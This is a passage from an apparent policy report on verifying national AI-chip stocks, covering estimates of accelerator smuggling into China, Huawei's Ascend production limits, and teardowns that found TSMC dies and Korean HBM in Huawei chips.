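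| Evidence | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined interval is narrower because Epoch AI averages results from the two sides, so a very high result on one side is usually offset by an ordinary one on the other. This is reasonable if the errors on the two sides are independent, but they probably aren't fully independent, because both sides depend on what journalists found and five of the smaller cases appear in both. The interval should probably be somewhat wider.

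Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI cites one of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, from an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. But he started from an earlier estimate for 2024 by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and Epoch AI modelled the resale part of its own estimate on the same work. The three estimates therefore support each other less than independent ones would.

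### The forecast for cloud providers

Before much smuggling was happening, Fist and Grunewald's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (CNAS, 2023) tried to forecast it by simulating how many chips smugglers could move if they made a concerted effort. In one route, many shell companies each buy a few chips from resellers. In the other, a few real cloud providers act as fronts, buy in bulk and send part of the stock to China. A chart that appears to be from this paper gives a median of 18,000 chips a year for the cloud-provider route, with a 95% interval from 1,600 to 200,000. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, a longer study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives 14,000 for the same route in 2025, with an interval from 900 to 210,000.

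These figures can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's 660,000. They are forecasts for one route in one year and count chips of any model, while Epoch AI estimates what arrived by all routes over two years, in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's closest figure, a median of 280,000 chips for 2025 by all routes, is above the top of the simulated range for cloud providers.

The forecast also looks low compared with one case. Epoch AI estimates that the Super Micro servers amount to about 80,000 chips over two years. If only half of them reached China, the scheme moved about 20,000 chips a year, slightly more than the forecast's median for the entire cloud-provider route.

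*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, eleven times their earlier median of 12,500. It gives only a 20% chance that smugglers were using the cloud-provider route at scale that year, yet the two largest cases in Epoch AI's database both involve a single company buying in bulk. A verifier should be cautious about both ends of any smuggling range that rests on assumptions rather than counts.

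### Chips can also arrive unrecorded

Almost all of this research concerns chips diverted from other countries to China. An importing state such as the UAE may have fewer chips than its delivery records indicate if some were smuggled out, or more if some were smuggled in. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. An audit based on the first delivery would have counted those chips in India's stock.

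Let *A* be the chips that arrive without appearing on the state's delivery list, and *L* the chips that leave without appearing in its exports. The balance from the previous section becomes

*H* = *D* − *E* − *R* − *V* + *A* − *L*

A hypothetical state has 100,000 recorded deliveries and no exports or retirements. Smugglers have taken 5,000 chips out and brought 20,000 in. Inspectors find the 95,000 listed chips that are still there. Without the last two terms, the balance leaves a remainder of 5,000. The state can truthfully say those chips were stolen, but another 20,000 are hidden.

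Inspectors can detect *L* by asking to see listed chips, but they can't detect *A* that way, because the smuggled chips are on some other country's list. To estimate *A*, the verifier has to know how many chips are missing elsewhere and where they might have gone. No public estimate of diversion into the Gulf states seems to exist, and the figures for China are a poor substitute. Smugglers take chips to China today because American law keeps them out. Under an agreement that limited everyone, smugglers would have more reason to take chips wherever inspections were weakest.

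An average error rate would not help much, because the error may be close to zero for most importing states but could be very large for a few. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling into China is about 3% of the world's AI compute. Applied to a state with 100,000 accelerators, that rate would give an error of 3,000. But the large cases are concentrated in a few companies, and a single buyer like Megaspeed could make the count wrong by 50,000.

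### What smuggling adds to China's balance

For China, smuggled chips count as imports, *I*. Foreign fabs made them, so they are not in Chinese fabs' production records, and they are not in sellers' records of legal sales to China either. At Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips would be roughly a third of all the AI compute in the country, and at the top of its interval they would be more than half. The interval is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, thirteen times the size of the largest facility that Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might be able to conceal. A perfect count at every Chinese fab would not narrow the interval.

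Trade statistics give a partial view of chip smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS searched trade data for shipments that openly named restricted Nvidia chips and found 50 diverted shipments, worth just $13.4 million. Comparing two countries' totals therefore seems to reveal far more than looking for suspicious entries, but it works only if at least one of the two countries records the goods. Chinese officials have had little reason to leave these chips out, because China does not prohibit their sale, but they would have a reason under an agreement that capped China's stock.

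An estimate of demand can't settle how many chips were smuggled either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the AI work done by Chinese companies and concludes that it requires about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague's count of supply, which includes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad, came to 2.7 million. The article describes the demand method as the less precise of the two and partly guesswork. The smuggling figure could be wrong by several hundred thousand and the totals would still roughly match.

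China could reduce the uncertainty by declaring the smuggled chips. Many are probably in ordinary data centres, where inspectors could check their serial numbers against Nvidia's records. The owners might fear exposing their suppliers to American prosecutors, so the agreement would probably have to rule out using the declarations in court. But if China declared 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and the true total could be as high as 1.6 million, as many as 940,000 could still be undeclared.

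### Counting from the worldwide total

Supply audits can still count smuggled chips, because Nvidia made every one of them and has them in its production records. If the verifier knows how many chips the foreign designers have ever sold, and subtracts all those that inspectors have found anywhere in the world, the remainder is the number missing, even if paperwork in Malaysia is false.

Koopmanschap and Barten used this kind of subtraction to reach their rough ceiling of a million hidden chips. Outsiders have to estimate worldwide sales from sources such as earnings reports and company disclosures, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes. A verifier with the designers' lists could be much more accurate because it would be matching individual chips.

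The number of missing chips is hard to measure because it is small compared with the total. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI corrected a mistake in April 2026 in how it had subtracted the chips owned by Oracle. The mistake had inflated its worldwide total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, which is more than its median estimate for all smuggling into China. Serial numbers would prevent that sort of mistake, but Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of global AI compute. Inspectors would therefore have to count those companies' chips to within a fraction of a percent before they could measure how many might be hidden in China.

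A worldwide gap also doesn't show where the missing chips are. If 500,000 are unaccounted for, any of them could be in China, Malaysia, the UAE or a scrapyard. Without evidence of where they went, the verifier has to allow for up to 500,000 extra chips in each country, although they can't be in all of them at once. Records of the last buyer help estimate where a chip is, since one last sold to a firm in Kuala Lumpur is more likely to be in Shenzhen than one last sold to Microsoft in Iowa, but such estimates would not establish a firm upper limit for any country.

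The total also includes only accelerators that foreign designers sold. It would leave out the dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC through intermediaries and packaged into its own accelerators, as well as every chip made in China.

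## What China can make without foreign suppliers

Chinese companies can now carry out every step of manufacturing an AI accelerator inside the country, so China is a producing state. But its fabs still rely heavily on foreign machines, and part of its 2026 output contains foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled in.

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is the main Chinese maker of logic dies for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest memory maker. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026. About 990,000 of them use kinds of memory that Chinese plants could supply, and the other 510,000 need foreign memory.

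| Stage | What China makes | What it still imports | What it is using up from stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 7 nm-class dies, mostly at SMIC | Nothing legally | Dies that TSMC made for Huawei through an intermediary |
| Memory | Ordinary memory in volume, HBM in disputed quantities | Smuggled HBM | Korean HBM bought before the end of 2024 |
| Packaging | Assembly at several large firms | Bonding machines | No known stock |
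| Machines and materials | Some etching, polishing and bonding tools | Lithography and many other tools, some chemicals | Tools bought ahead of export controls |

### Logic dies

SMIC has made Ascend dies on two processes, N+2 and N+3. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) puts them at roughly 7 nm and 6 nm, but these labels are loose, so transistor density is a better way to compare processes. According to Epoch AI, N+3 fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser than N+3. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and Epoch expects SMIC to get no further than a 5 nm equivalent this decade.

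*China AI Chips*, an overview by the consultancy ChoZan, gives a reported yield of 20% to 40% for SMIC's 7 nm process, compared with over 80% at a competitive fab. This is weak evidence for such an important number, but better public figures are hard to find.

Large dies make the problem worse. If defects fall at random on a wafer, with an average of *D* per square millimetre, a die of area *A* escapes them all with probability

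*Y* = e^(−*DA*)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70%. With the same density of defects, an 800 mm² die would have a yield of 12%. The formula gives a yield of about 18% for the roughly 665 mm² dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main model in 2025, and about 35% for the 400 mm² dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. Epoch thinks Huawei probably made the dies smaller to raise the yield.

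A wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies or 140 of the smaller ones. In this example, it would give about 14 good large dies or 50 good small ones. Each accelerator needs two dies, so one wafer would make about seven 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s. The 70% is only an assumption, and the real numbers could be quite different.

SMIC seems to have enough wafers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. Even at seven 910Cs per wafer, 60,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 5 million 910Cs a year. But SMIC used most of this capacity for other chips, especially phone processors, which are smaller and more profitable.

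Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that SMIC's wafers take about eight months to become finished Ascend accelerators, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. If production took eight months and Huawei finished 100,000 accelerators a month, parts for about 800,000 more would be in production at any time. A verifier starting its count would have to decide how to treat these unfinished chips.

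Huawei is also building its own network of fabs. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC still made all of Huawei's high-volume chips, but they cited reports that the new fabs could together overtake SMIC in 2026. Tom's Hardware describes the new fabs as not yet fully operational. Once they are, an estimate based only on SMIC's capacity will be too low.

### Memory

HBM has been scarcer than logic dies. The United States announced controls on sales of HBM to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had obtained 13 million stacks, including 7 million that Samsung sold in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million chips.

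Most of those stacks are now inside accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that the rest, together with HBM smuggled in during 2025, could supply 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026 before running out. It estimates that HBM smuggled in during 2026 could supply another 80,000 accelerators. Epoch calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative because it infers the quantity from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

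It is less clear how much HBM China makes itself. CXMT began mass-producing HBM2, an old generation, in 2024, according to Geopolitical Monitor's *US Export Controls and China's 'Good Enough' AI Stack*. Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, can supply enough memory for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version of the 950 with fast memory.

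The two estimates are close but not independent, because Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's wafers. Epoch also assumes that CXMT reaches its forecast capacity only at the end of each year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator. Together, these timing assumptions reduce its 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

More recent reporting casts doubt on even the lower figure. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, says that no Chinese maker yet produces HBM in volume, and that Huawei is shipping its own HBM without naming the source. Each 950DT uses four stacks, so 240,000 of them would need nearly a million stacks. Either Huawei has made far fewer 950DTs than Epoch expects, or it is getting HBM from a source that outsiders have not identified. The second would be worse for a verifier.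 The chips are in demand. The Straits Times reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at one data centre in Inner Mongolia.

Huawei calls its in-house memory HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0. Tom's Hardware says Huawei developed both with CXMT, but Huawei has disclosed little about who makes them or in what quantities. HiZQ 2.0 is in the 950DT version of the chip. The 950PR version has much slower memory, which Epoch AI thinks is probably similar to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones. A purported photograph of the 950PR shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

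This substitution seems to have worked. Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026, half of Epoch's total for the year. In 2025, Patel and colleagues had judged slower memory unsuitable for leading models and large-scale use, and they expected Huawei to make fewer than a million accelerators in 2026 if it got no more foreign HBM. The 950PR is a more limited chip, mainly for processing a user's prompt, which needs less memory bandwidth than generating the answer. But a verifier that counted only HBM would miss it.

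### Packaging, machines and materials

China has a large packaging industry, which Epoch AI considers a national strength. Companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists advanced packaging, along with HBM and advanced logic, as severely constrained. Both could be right, because ordinary assembly is much easier than mounting large logic dies and memory stacks on a shared layer of silicon wiring. Epoch's forecasts of domestic output assume that memory is the limit, so they are too high if packaging limits output more.

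Many of the machines for the most advanced packaging come from Europe and Japan, and export controls cover few of them. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Chinese toolmakers are trying to catch up. One of them, Naura, unveiled its own bonding machine in March 2026.

Fabs depend even more on foreign equipment. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* estimated that Huawei's network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign machines in 2024, which would make it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. More than half of the equipment came from American companies. Some Chinese fabs install domestic machines next to foreign ones and run the same experiments on both, so domestic toolmakers can learn from the results. Chinese fabs also rely on foreign materials. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* says SMIC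 and CXMT were still receiving chemicals and materials that only one foreign supplier makes.

In October 2024, *Fab Whack-A-Mole* predicted that existing Chinese fabs would be severely handicapped, or even inoperable, within six months if foreign suppliers stopped selling and servicing equipment altogether. Chinese firms have since had two years to stockpile parts and develop substitutes. This dependence may give other countries leverage over China's production, but a verifier can't use it to work out how much China is producing, because an imported machine can run for years after the seller records the sale.

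### Estimates of annual output

The best-known official figure comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the US Commerce Department. In June 2025 he told a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee that Huawei's capacity for Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000". Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that he was responding to lawmakers' concerns that China was gaining ground. He also warned them against a false sense of security.

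Unofficial estimates are higher. Semiconductor Engineering's *China GenAI* forecast 400,000 Ascend units for 2025. McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, used 400,000 as its median case and 800,000 as its aggressive case. For 2026, Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* relays Bloomberg's reporting on Huawei's plans, and Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* cites J.P. Morgan and SemiAnalysis.

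In the table, a package is one finished accelerator.

| Year | Estimate | Unit | Source and date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | Ascend packages | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Supply-chain model |
| 2025 | At most 200,000 | Ascend "chips" (capacity) | Kessler, June 2025 | Not published |
| 2025 | 400,000 | Ascend units | Semiconductor Engineering, 2025 | Industry reports |
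| 2025 | 400,000 or 800,000 | 910C packages | McGuire, December 2025 | High end of public estimates, then double |
| 2025 | 805,000 | Ascend packages | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Supply-chain model |
| 2025 | 800,000 | Ascend packages | Epoch AI, 2026 | Own estimate |
| 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 | 910C packages with Chinese HBM | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Forecast of CXMT's output |
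| 2026 | 600,000 | 910C packages | Bloomberg, via Particle.news, 2025 | Huawei's reported plans |
| 2026 | Up to 1.6 million | Ascend dies | Bloomberg, via Particle.news, 2025 | Huawei's reported plans |
| 2026 | 1 million or 2 million | Ascend packages | McGuire, December 2025 | Assumed growth from 2025 |
| 2026 | Over 1 million | Huawei and Cambricon accelerators | Tom's Hardware, December 2025 | Analysts' forecasts |
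| 2026 | 1.5 million | Ascend packages | Epoch AI, 2026 | Sum of memory sources |
| 2026 | 880,000 | H100-equivalents | Epoch AI, 2026 | The same packages, by performance |

Bloomberg's figures of 1.6 million dies and 600,000 packages are compatible because they refer to the same plan. The 600,000 packages are 910Cs, which would use 1.2 million dies at two per package, and the other 400,000 dies would go into other products or into stock. Counting each die as a finished accelerator would overstate Huawei's output.

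Even specialists get estimates of Huawei's output wrong. McGuire writes that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because HBM was scarce. SemiAnalysis's own report gives 805,000 finished chips for 2025, and 250,000 to 300,000 is the number that Chinese HBM could support in 2026. The 1.5 million resembles SemiAnalysis's estimate of how many chips, rather than dies, SMIC could supply logic for, which was a million 910Cs and almost half a million older 910Bs. Those would take about 2.5 million dies, since a 910C has two dies and a 910B has one. McGuire may have been using an earlier SemiAnalysis estimate, but his aggressive case of 800,000, which he calls double the highest public estimate, was slightly below a figure that SemiAnalysis had published three months before.

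The number of packages is also a poor measure of computing capacity. Epoch AI rates an Ascend 950 at about half an H100, and its totals imply that a 910C is about 0.8 of an H100. At those rates, and counting a 910B as half a 910C, Huawei made roughly 580,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. Between 2025 and 2026, the number of accelerators would grow by almost 90% but computing capacity by only about 50%, because the newer chips are weaker.

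These ratings come from specifications. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who say that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100 in practice. An agreement would have to set one conversion rate for each chip model, or the two sides could count the same chips and get different totals.

Most of the estimates also leave out China's other chip designers, such as Cambricon, Hygon, Baidu and Alibaba. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of China's domestic AI compute production at 80%. If that holds for 2026, the country's total output would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, including 220,000 from companies other than Huawei.

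### Why the estimates differ

An outsider estimating production from logic dies has to guess both the yield and the share of SMIC's wafers that go to Ascend. If SMIC uses 5,000 wafers a month for the 910C at a yield of 20%, it makes about 480,000 accelerators a year. If it uses 20,000 wafers a month at a yield of 40%, it makes about 3.8 million. SMIC could switch from one allocation to the other by making fewer phone chips, and nothing would change outside the fab.

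Patel and colleagues calculated that China's logic capacity could support over 5 million Huawei 910Cs in 2026, but that its domestically made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could support only about 300,000. An analyst's total therefore depends mostly on which component they think is scarcest, and on whether Huawei has a way around the shortage, as it did with the 950PR.

Many of the sources also have an interest in the answer. Kessler's department runs the export controls, and a low figure suggests that they work. McGuire used his estimates to argue for keeping the controls, and Patel and colleagues used theirs to argue for tighter ones. Huawei wants customers to believe it can deliver. According to American Affairs, unlisted companies and selective leaks to the media have made China's progress harder than ever to assess. Under an agreement that limited AI chips, the incentives would change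 because China would benefit from a low count.

The table's highest estimate for 2025 is four times its lowest. The gap is roughly 420,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, more than four times Koopmanschap and Barten's upper figure for a concealed facility. The estimates may differ partly because Kessler spoke of production capacity and may not have counted accelerators built from TSMC's dies. The figure of about 800,000 has more published reasoning behind it, but SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI share important inputs, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be.

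### Huawei's sales and the Ascend roadmap

In September 2026, Huawei said that customers had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 910C supernodes, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A supernode is a group of accelerators linked closely enough to work as one computer. If Huawei's figure is accurate and each supernode has the standard 384 accelerators, at least 384,000 Ascend 910Cs exist.

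One Chinese report, *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布* (董, 2026), attributes the 1,000 supernodes to the newer Ascend 950 instead. That is unlikely, because the 950 supernode Huawei displayed in July had 1,024 accelerators. Building 1,000 of these supernodes would take over a million 950s, nearly as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026.

Huawei also says that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) attributes the claim to Eric Xu, one of the company's leaders, and notes that Huawei admits data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect. The claim is plausible. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. Chinese chip suppliers would have 56%, and chips that Chinese internet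 companies design for themselves would have 23%. Huawei would need three-eighths of the Chinese suppliers' share to match all foreign suppliers combined.

Market share is poor evidence of production. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive has said the company's share in China has dropped to zero. If Nvidia has hardly any legal sales there, Huawei could outsell it without making many chips.

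At its annual conference on 17 September 2026, Huawei announced earlier dates for its next chips. 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), a Chinese account of the keynote, lists them. The last column below assumes that Huawei meets its target of doubling computing performance with each generation.

| Chip | Planned availability | Change from the earlier plan | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 2026 | – | 0.5 |
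| Ascend 960DT | First quarter of 2027 | Three quarters earlier | 1 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | One quarter earlier | 1 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | – | 2 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | – | 4 |

The figure for the 960 fits Huawei's specifications. Huawei says a supernode of 4,096 chips will deliver 8 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 2 petaflops per chip, which is almost exactly the H100's rating.

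An earlier launch date doesn't ease the shortage of Ascend chips, which Huawei acknowledged at the same conference (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Epoch AI expects most of the improvement up to the Ascend 970 to come from larger dies or more dies per package, both of which make the chips harder to manufacture.

If Huawei keeps to its roadmap, a verifier will have to count chips more accurately each year. Missing 100,000 accelerators would leave 50,000 H100-equivalents uncounted if they were Ascend 950s, and 200,000 if they were Ascend 970s.

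## What teardowns of Huawei's Ascend chips revealed

Until October 2024, many outsiders assumed that SMIC made the logic dies in Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which Huawei sells as Chinese products. Then a laboratory opened an Ascend processor and found a die made by TSMC, which had been barred from supplying Huawei since September 2020. An inspector counting wafers at SMIC would have missed that die.

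### How a laboratory identifies a chip's maker

In a teardown, technicians take a product apart to see how it was made. They usually begin by photographing the package and X-raying it to count the dies and memory stacks inside. They then dissolve or grind away the casing. The bare die often has tiny markings, such as a part number, which the designer drew into one of the metal layers. The technicians measure the die and remove its layers one at a time, photographing the arrangement of processor cores, memory and wiring. Finally, they cut through the die and examine the exposed edge with an electron microscope, which can show features a few nanometres across.

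The cross-section is the best evidence of which foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs) made the die, because the foundry's process determines how closely the wires can run, what shape the transistors have and how the metal layers are stacked. SemiAnalysis opened its own teardown laboratory in 2026 and began with a phone processor made on SMIC's N+3 process. The processor's closest wires were 32.5 nm apart, measured from middle to middle, compared with 36 nm in a current Intel chip, according to Tom's Hardware. But SMIC's process fits far fewer transistors into the same area than Intel's, so a laboratory has to compare several dimensions before it names a maker.

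| Evidence | What it identifies | How hard it is to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Printing on the package | The seller, the model and often the assembly date | Easy, because anyone can reprint it |
| Markings on the die | The design, and sometimes its year | Easy for the designer before production, hard afterwards |
| Die size and layout | The design | Hard, because the layout is the working circuit |
| Dimensions in cross-section | The foundry and its process | Very hard, because another foundry would have to copy the process |

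TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis*, a full examination of the first Ascend 910, identifies the chip by its part number, names its manufacturing process as TSMC's N7+, and describes its metal layers and memory cells. TSMC made that chip legally, before the American ban.

A chip's layout alone can mislead people about which foundry made it. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compared photographs of the Ascend 910 and its successor, the 910B, and described the 910B as SMIC's work. The 910B had fewer cores and a clearly different layout, which showed that Huawei had redesigned the chip. But a foundry can make any design that fits its process, and TSMC turned out to be making the 910B too.

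Amateur teardowns can also fail to settle who made a chip. In 2025, a social media user took apart Huawei's Kunpeng 930 server processor and attributed its computing dies to TSMC and another die in the same package to SMIC. TrendForce's *Huawei’s 5nm Kunpeng 930 Leak Raises Big Question* (2025) treated the maker of the computing dies as an open question. A verifier would therefore want to see the measurements behind an attribution and compare them with reference samples from each foundry.

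### From an Ascend 910B to Sophgo's order

The Canadian firm TechInsights takes chips apart and sells the results to subscribers. It bought an Atlas 300T A2, one of Huawei's accelerator cards, and sanded down its processor, an Ascend 910B, according to heise online's *Surprise*. On 22 October 2024, Bloomberg (2024) reported that TechInsights had found a TSMC-made die inside. TSMC said it had contacted the US Commerce Department on its own initiative and was not aware of being under investigation, according to TechNode (2024).

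A teardown can show that TSMC made a die, but finding out who ordered it requires the foundry's records. A foundry needs the customer's layout to make the masks that print the circuit, so it can compare a die from a teardown with its past orders. The die from the Ascend teardown matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, according to a Reuters story carried by The Japan Times (2025). TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the discovery, and the Commerce Department began investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo.

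John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote in a letter to the Commerce Department that Sophgo had ordered the wafers as if for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. At the time, a customer could lie to a foundry about a chip's specifications and final user. As in the alleged Super Micro scheme, the paperwork could be consistent because the buyer had lied about what the order was for. In this case, examining the product exposed the lie, about four years after the ban on supplying Huawei began.

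In 2025, a teardown of the 910C disproved an argument from people who still doubted what the earlier teardown meant. Early that year, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* had argued that TSMC had made only dies for the original Ascend 910, and that the 910B and 910C had "nothing to do with TSMC".

### How many dies Huawei obtained

Published estimates run from about 2 million to about 3 million dies. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) notes that this is enough for a million 910Cs, which use two dies each. But industry sources told CSIS that only about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, which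 would leave about 750,000.

In April 2025, SemiAnalysis gave a higher figure of 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Moolenaar cited Reuters for "nearly three million" in a December 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025). In his 2026 letter he wrote only of "millions" and cited SemiAnalysis, so neither letter adds new evidence about the number.

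SemiAnalysis's estimate had risen at least fivefold in six months. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei had obtained "thousands" of wafers through Sophgo and other Chinese designers, a low volume compared with SMIC's output. About 80 of these dies fit on a wafer. If 70% of them work, a wafer gives 56 good dies, so even 10,000 wafers would give only 560,000. Reaching 2.9 million would take about 52,000 wafers.

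The value of Sophgo's wafers offers a partial check on the number of dies. SemiAnalysis and Moolenaar put it at about $500 million. At the same assumed yield, that implies a price of about $9,700 per wafer for 2.9 million dies, or about $14,000 for 2 million. Anyone who knows what TSMC charged could tell which is more likely. However, Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, said in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* that he had not been able to validate the $500 million figure personally. He also described it as the value of one year's deliveries, in which case the total could be larger.

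TSMC's order records should show how many wafers it made to this design and when it shipped them. The officials who spoke to CSIS may have had access to those records, but neither TSMC nor the US government has published a count. A verifier with the records would not need to rely on any of these estimates, but it would still have to ask about other front companies, since Patel and colleagues mentioned several design firms besides Sophgo.

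### Foreign memory in the Ascend 910C

TechInsights announced on 25 August 2025 that it had received an Ascend 910C and finished its first analyses (TechInsights (2025)). Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) made the results public in October. TechInsights found TSMC logic dies in several samples of the 910C, along with an older type of HBM from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix.

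According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a newer or more advanced one. That is consistent with CSIS's account that a 910C is two 910B dies in one package. It is also consistent with Huawei having stockpiled the dies, because it could keep packaging them long after TSMC stopped delivering them.

The memory probably came from the Korean HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before the end of 2024. News of the planned American controls had leaked that August, four months before they took effect. CSIS says Huawei may have bought through shell companies.

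Moolenaar went further in his December 2025 letter, writing that Huawei's flagship chip "was not made in China, but in Taiwan and South Korea". This fairly describes the main components of the sampled chips, though not necessarily their packaging, and is too strong a claim about the whole product line. SemiAnalysis also found TSMC dies in every 910B and 910C it acquired, but a small sample can miss chips with SMIC dies. If a laboratory picked ten chips at random and found TSMC dies in all ten, SMIC could still have made the dies for up to about a quarter of all the chips, at 95% confidence. The samples were also not random, since they were the chips that a foreign buyer could get, which may have come from a few early batches.

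### The American case against TSMC

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* explains that export rules allow a penalty of up to twice the value of an illegal transaction. At that maximum, $1 billion would correspond to $500 million of wafers. The reported penalty and wafer value may therefore come from the same information, so their agreement is weak confirmation of either.

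In August 2026 Moolenaar still called the fine a "potential" penalty, and no settlement seems to have been announced since, although some accounts, including Notebookcheck's, say that TSMC has already been fined or has paid. Such a fine would far exceed earlier ones. The hard disk maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 for selling to Huawei, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, twice the value of the chipmaking equipment it had sent to SMIC. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) ranks this as the second-highest penalty in BIS's history.

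The rules for foundries have changed more than TSMC's legal position has. In January 2025, BIS issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which requires a foundry to presume that any chip made at 16 nm or below is a restricted AI chip unless it can show that one of several exceptions applies. The foundry can no longer rely only on the customer's word about what the chip does.

Four months later, BIS said it would stop enforcing a different regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in a July letter that this had removed the licence requirement the foundry rule depended on. Moolenaar thought the legal position was unclear, but as far as he knew, TSMC and other foundries were still complying.

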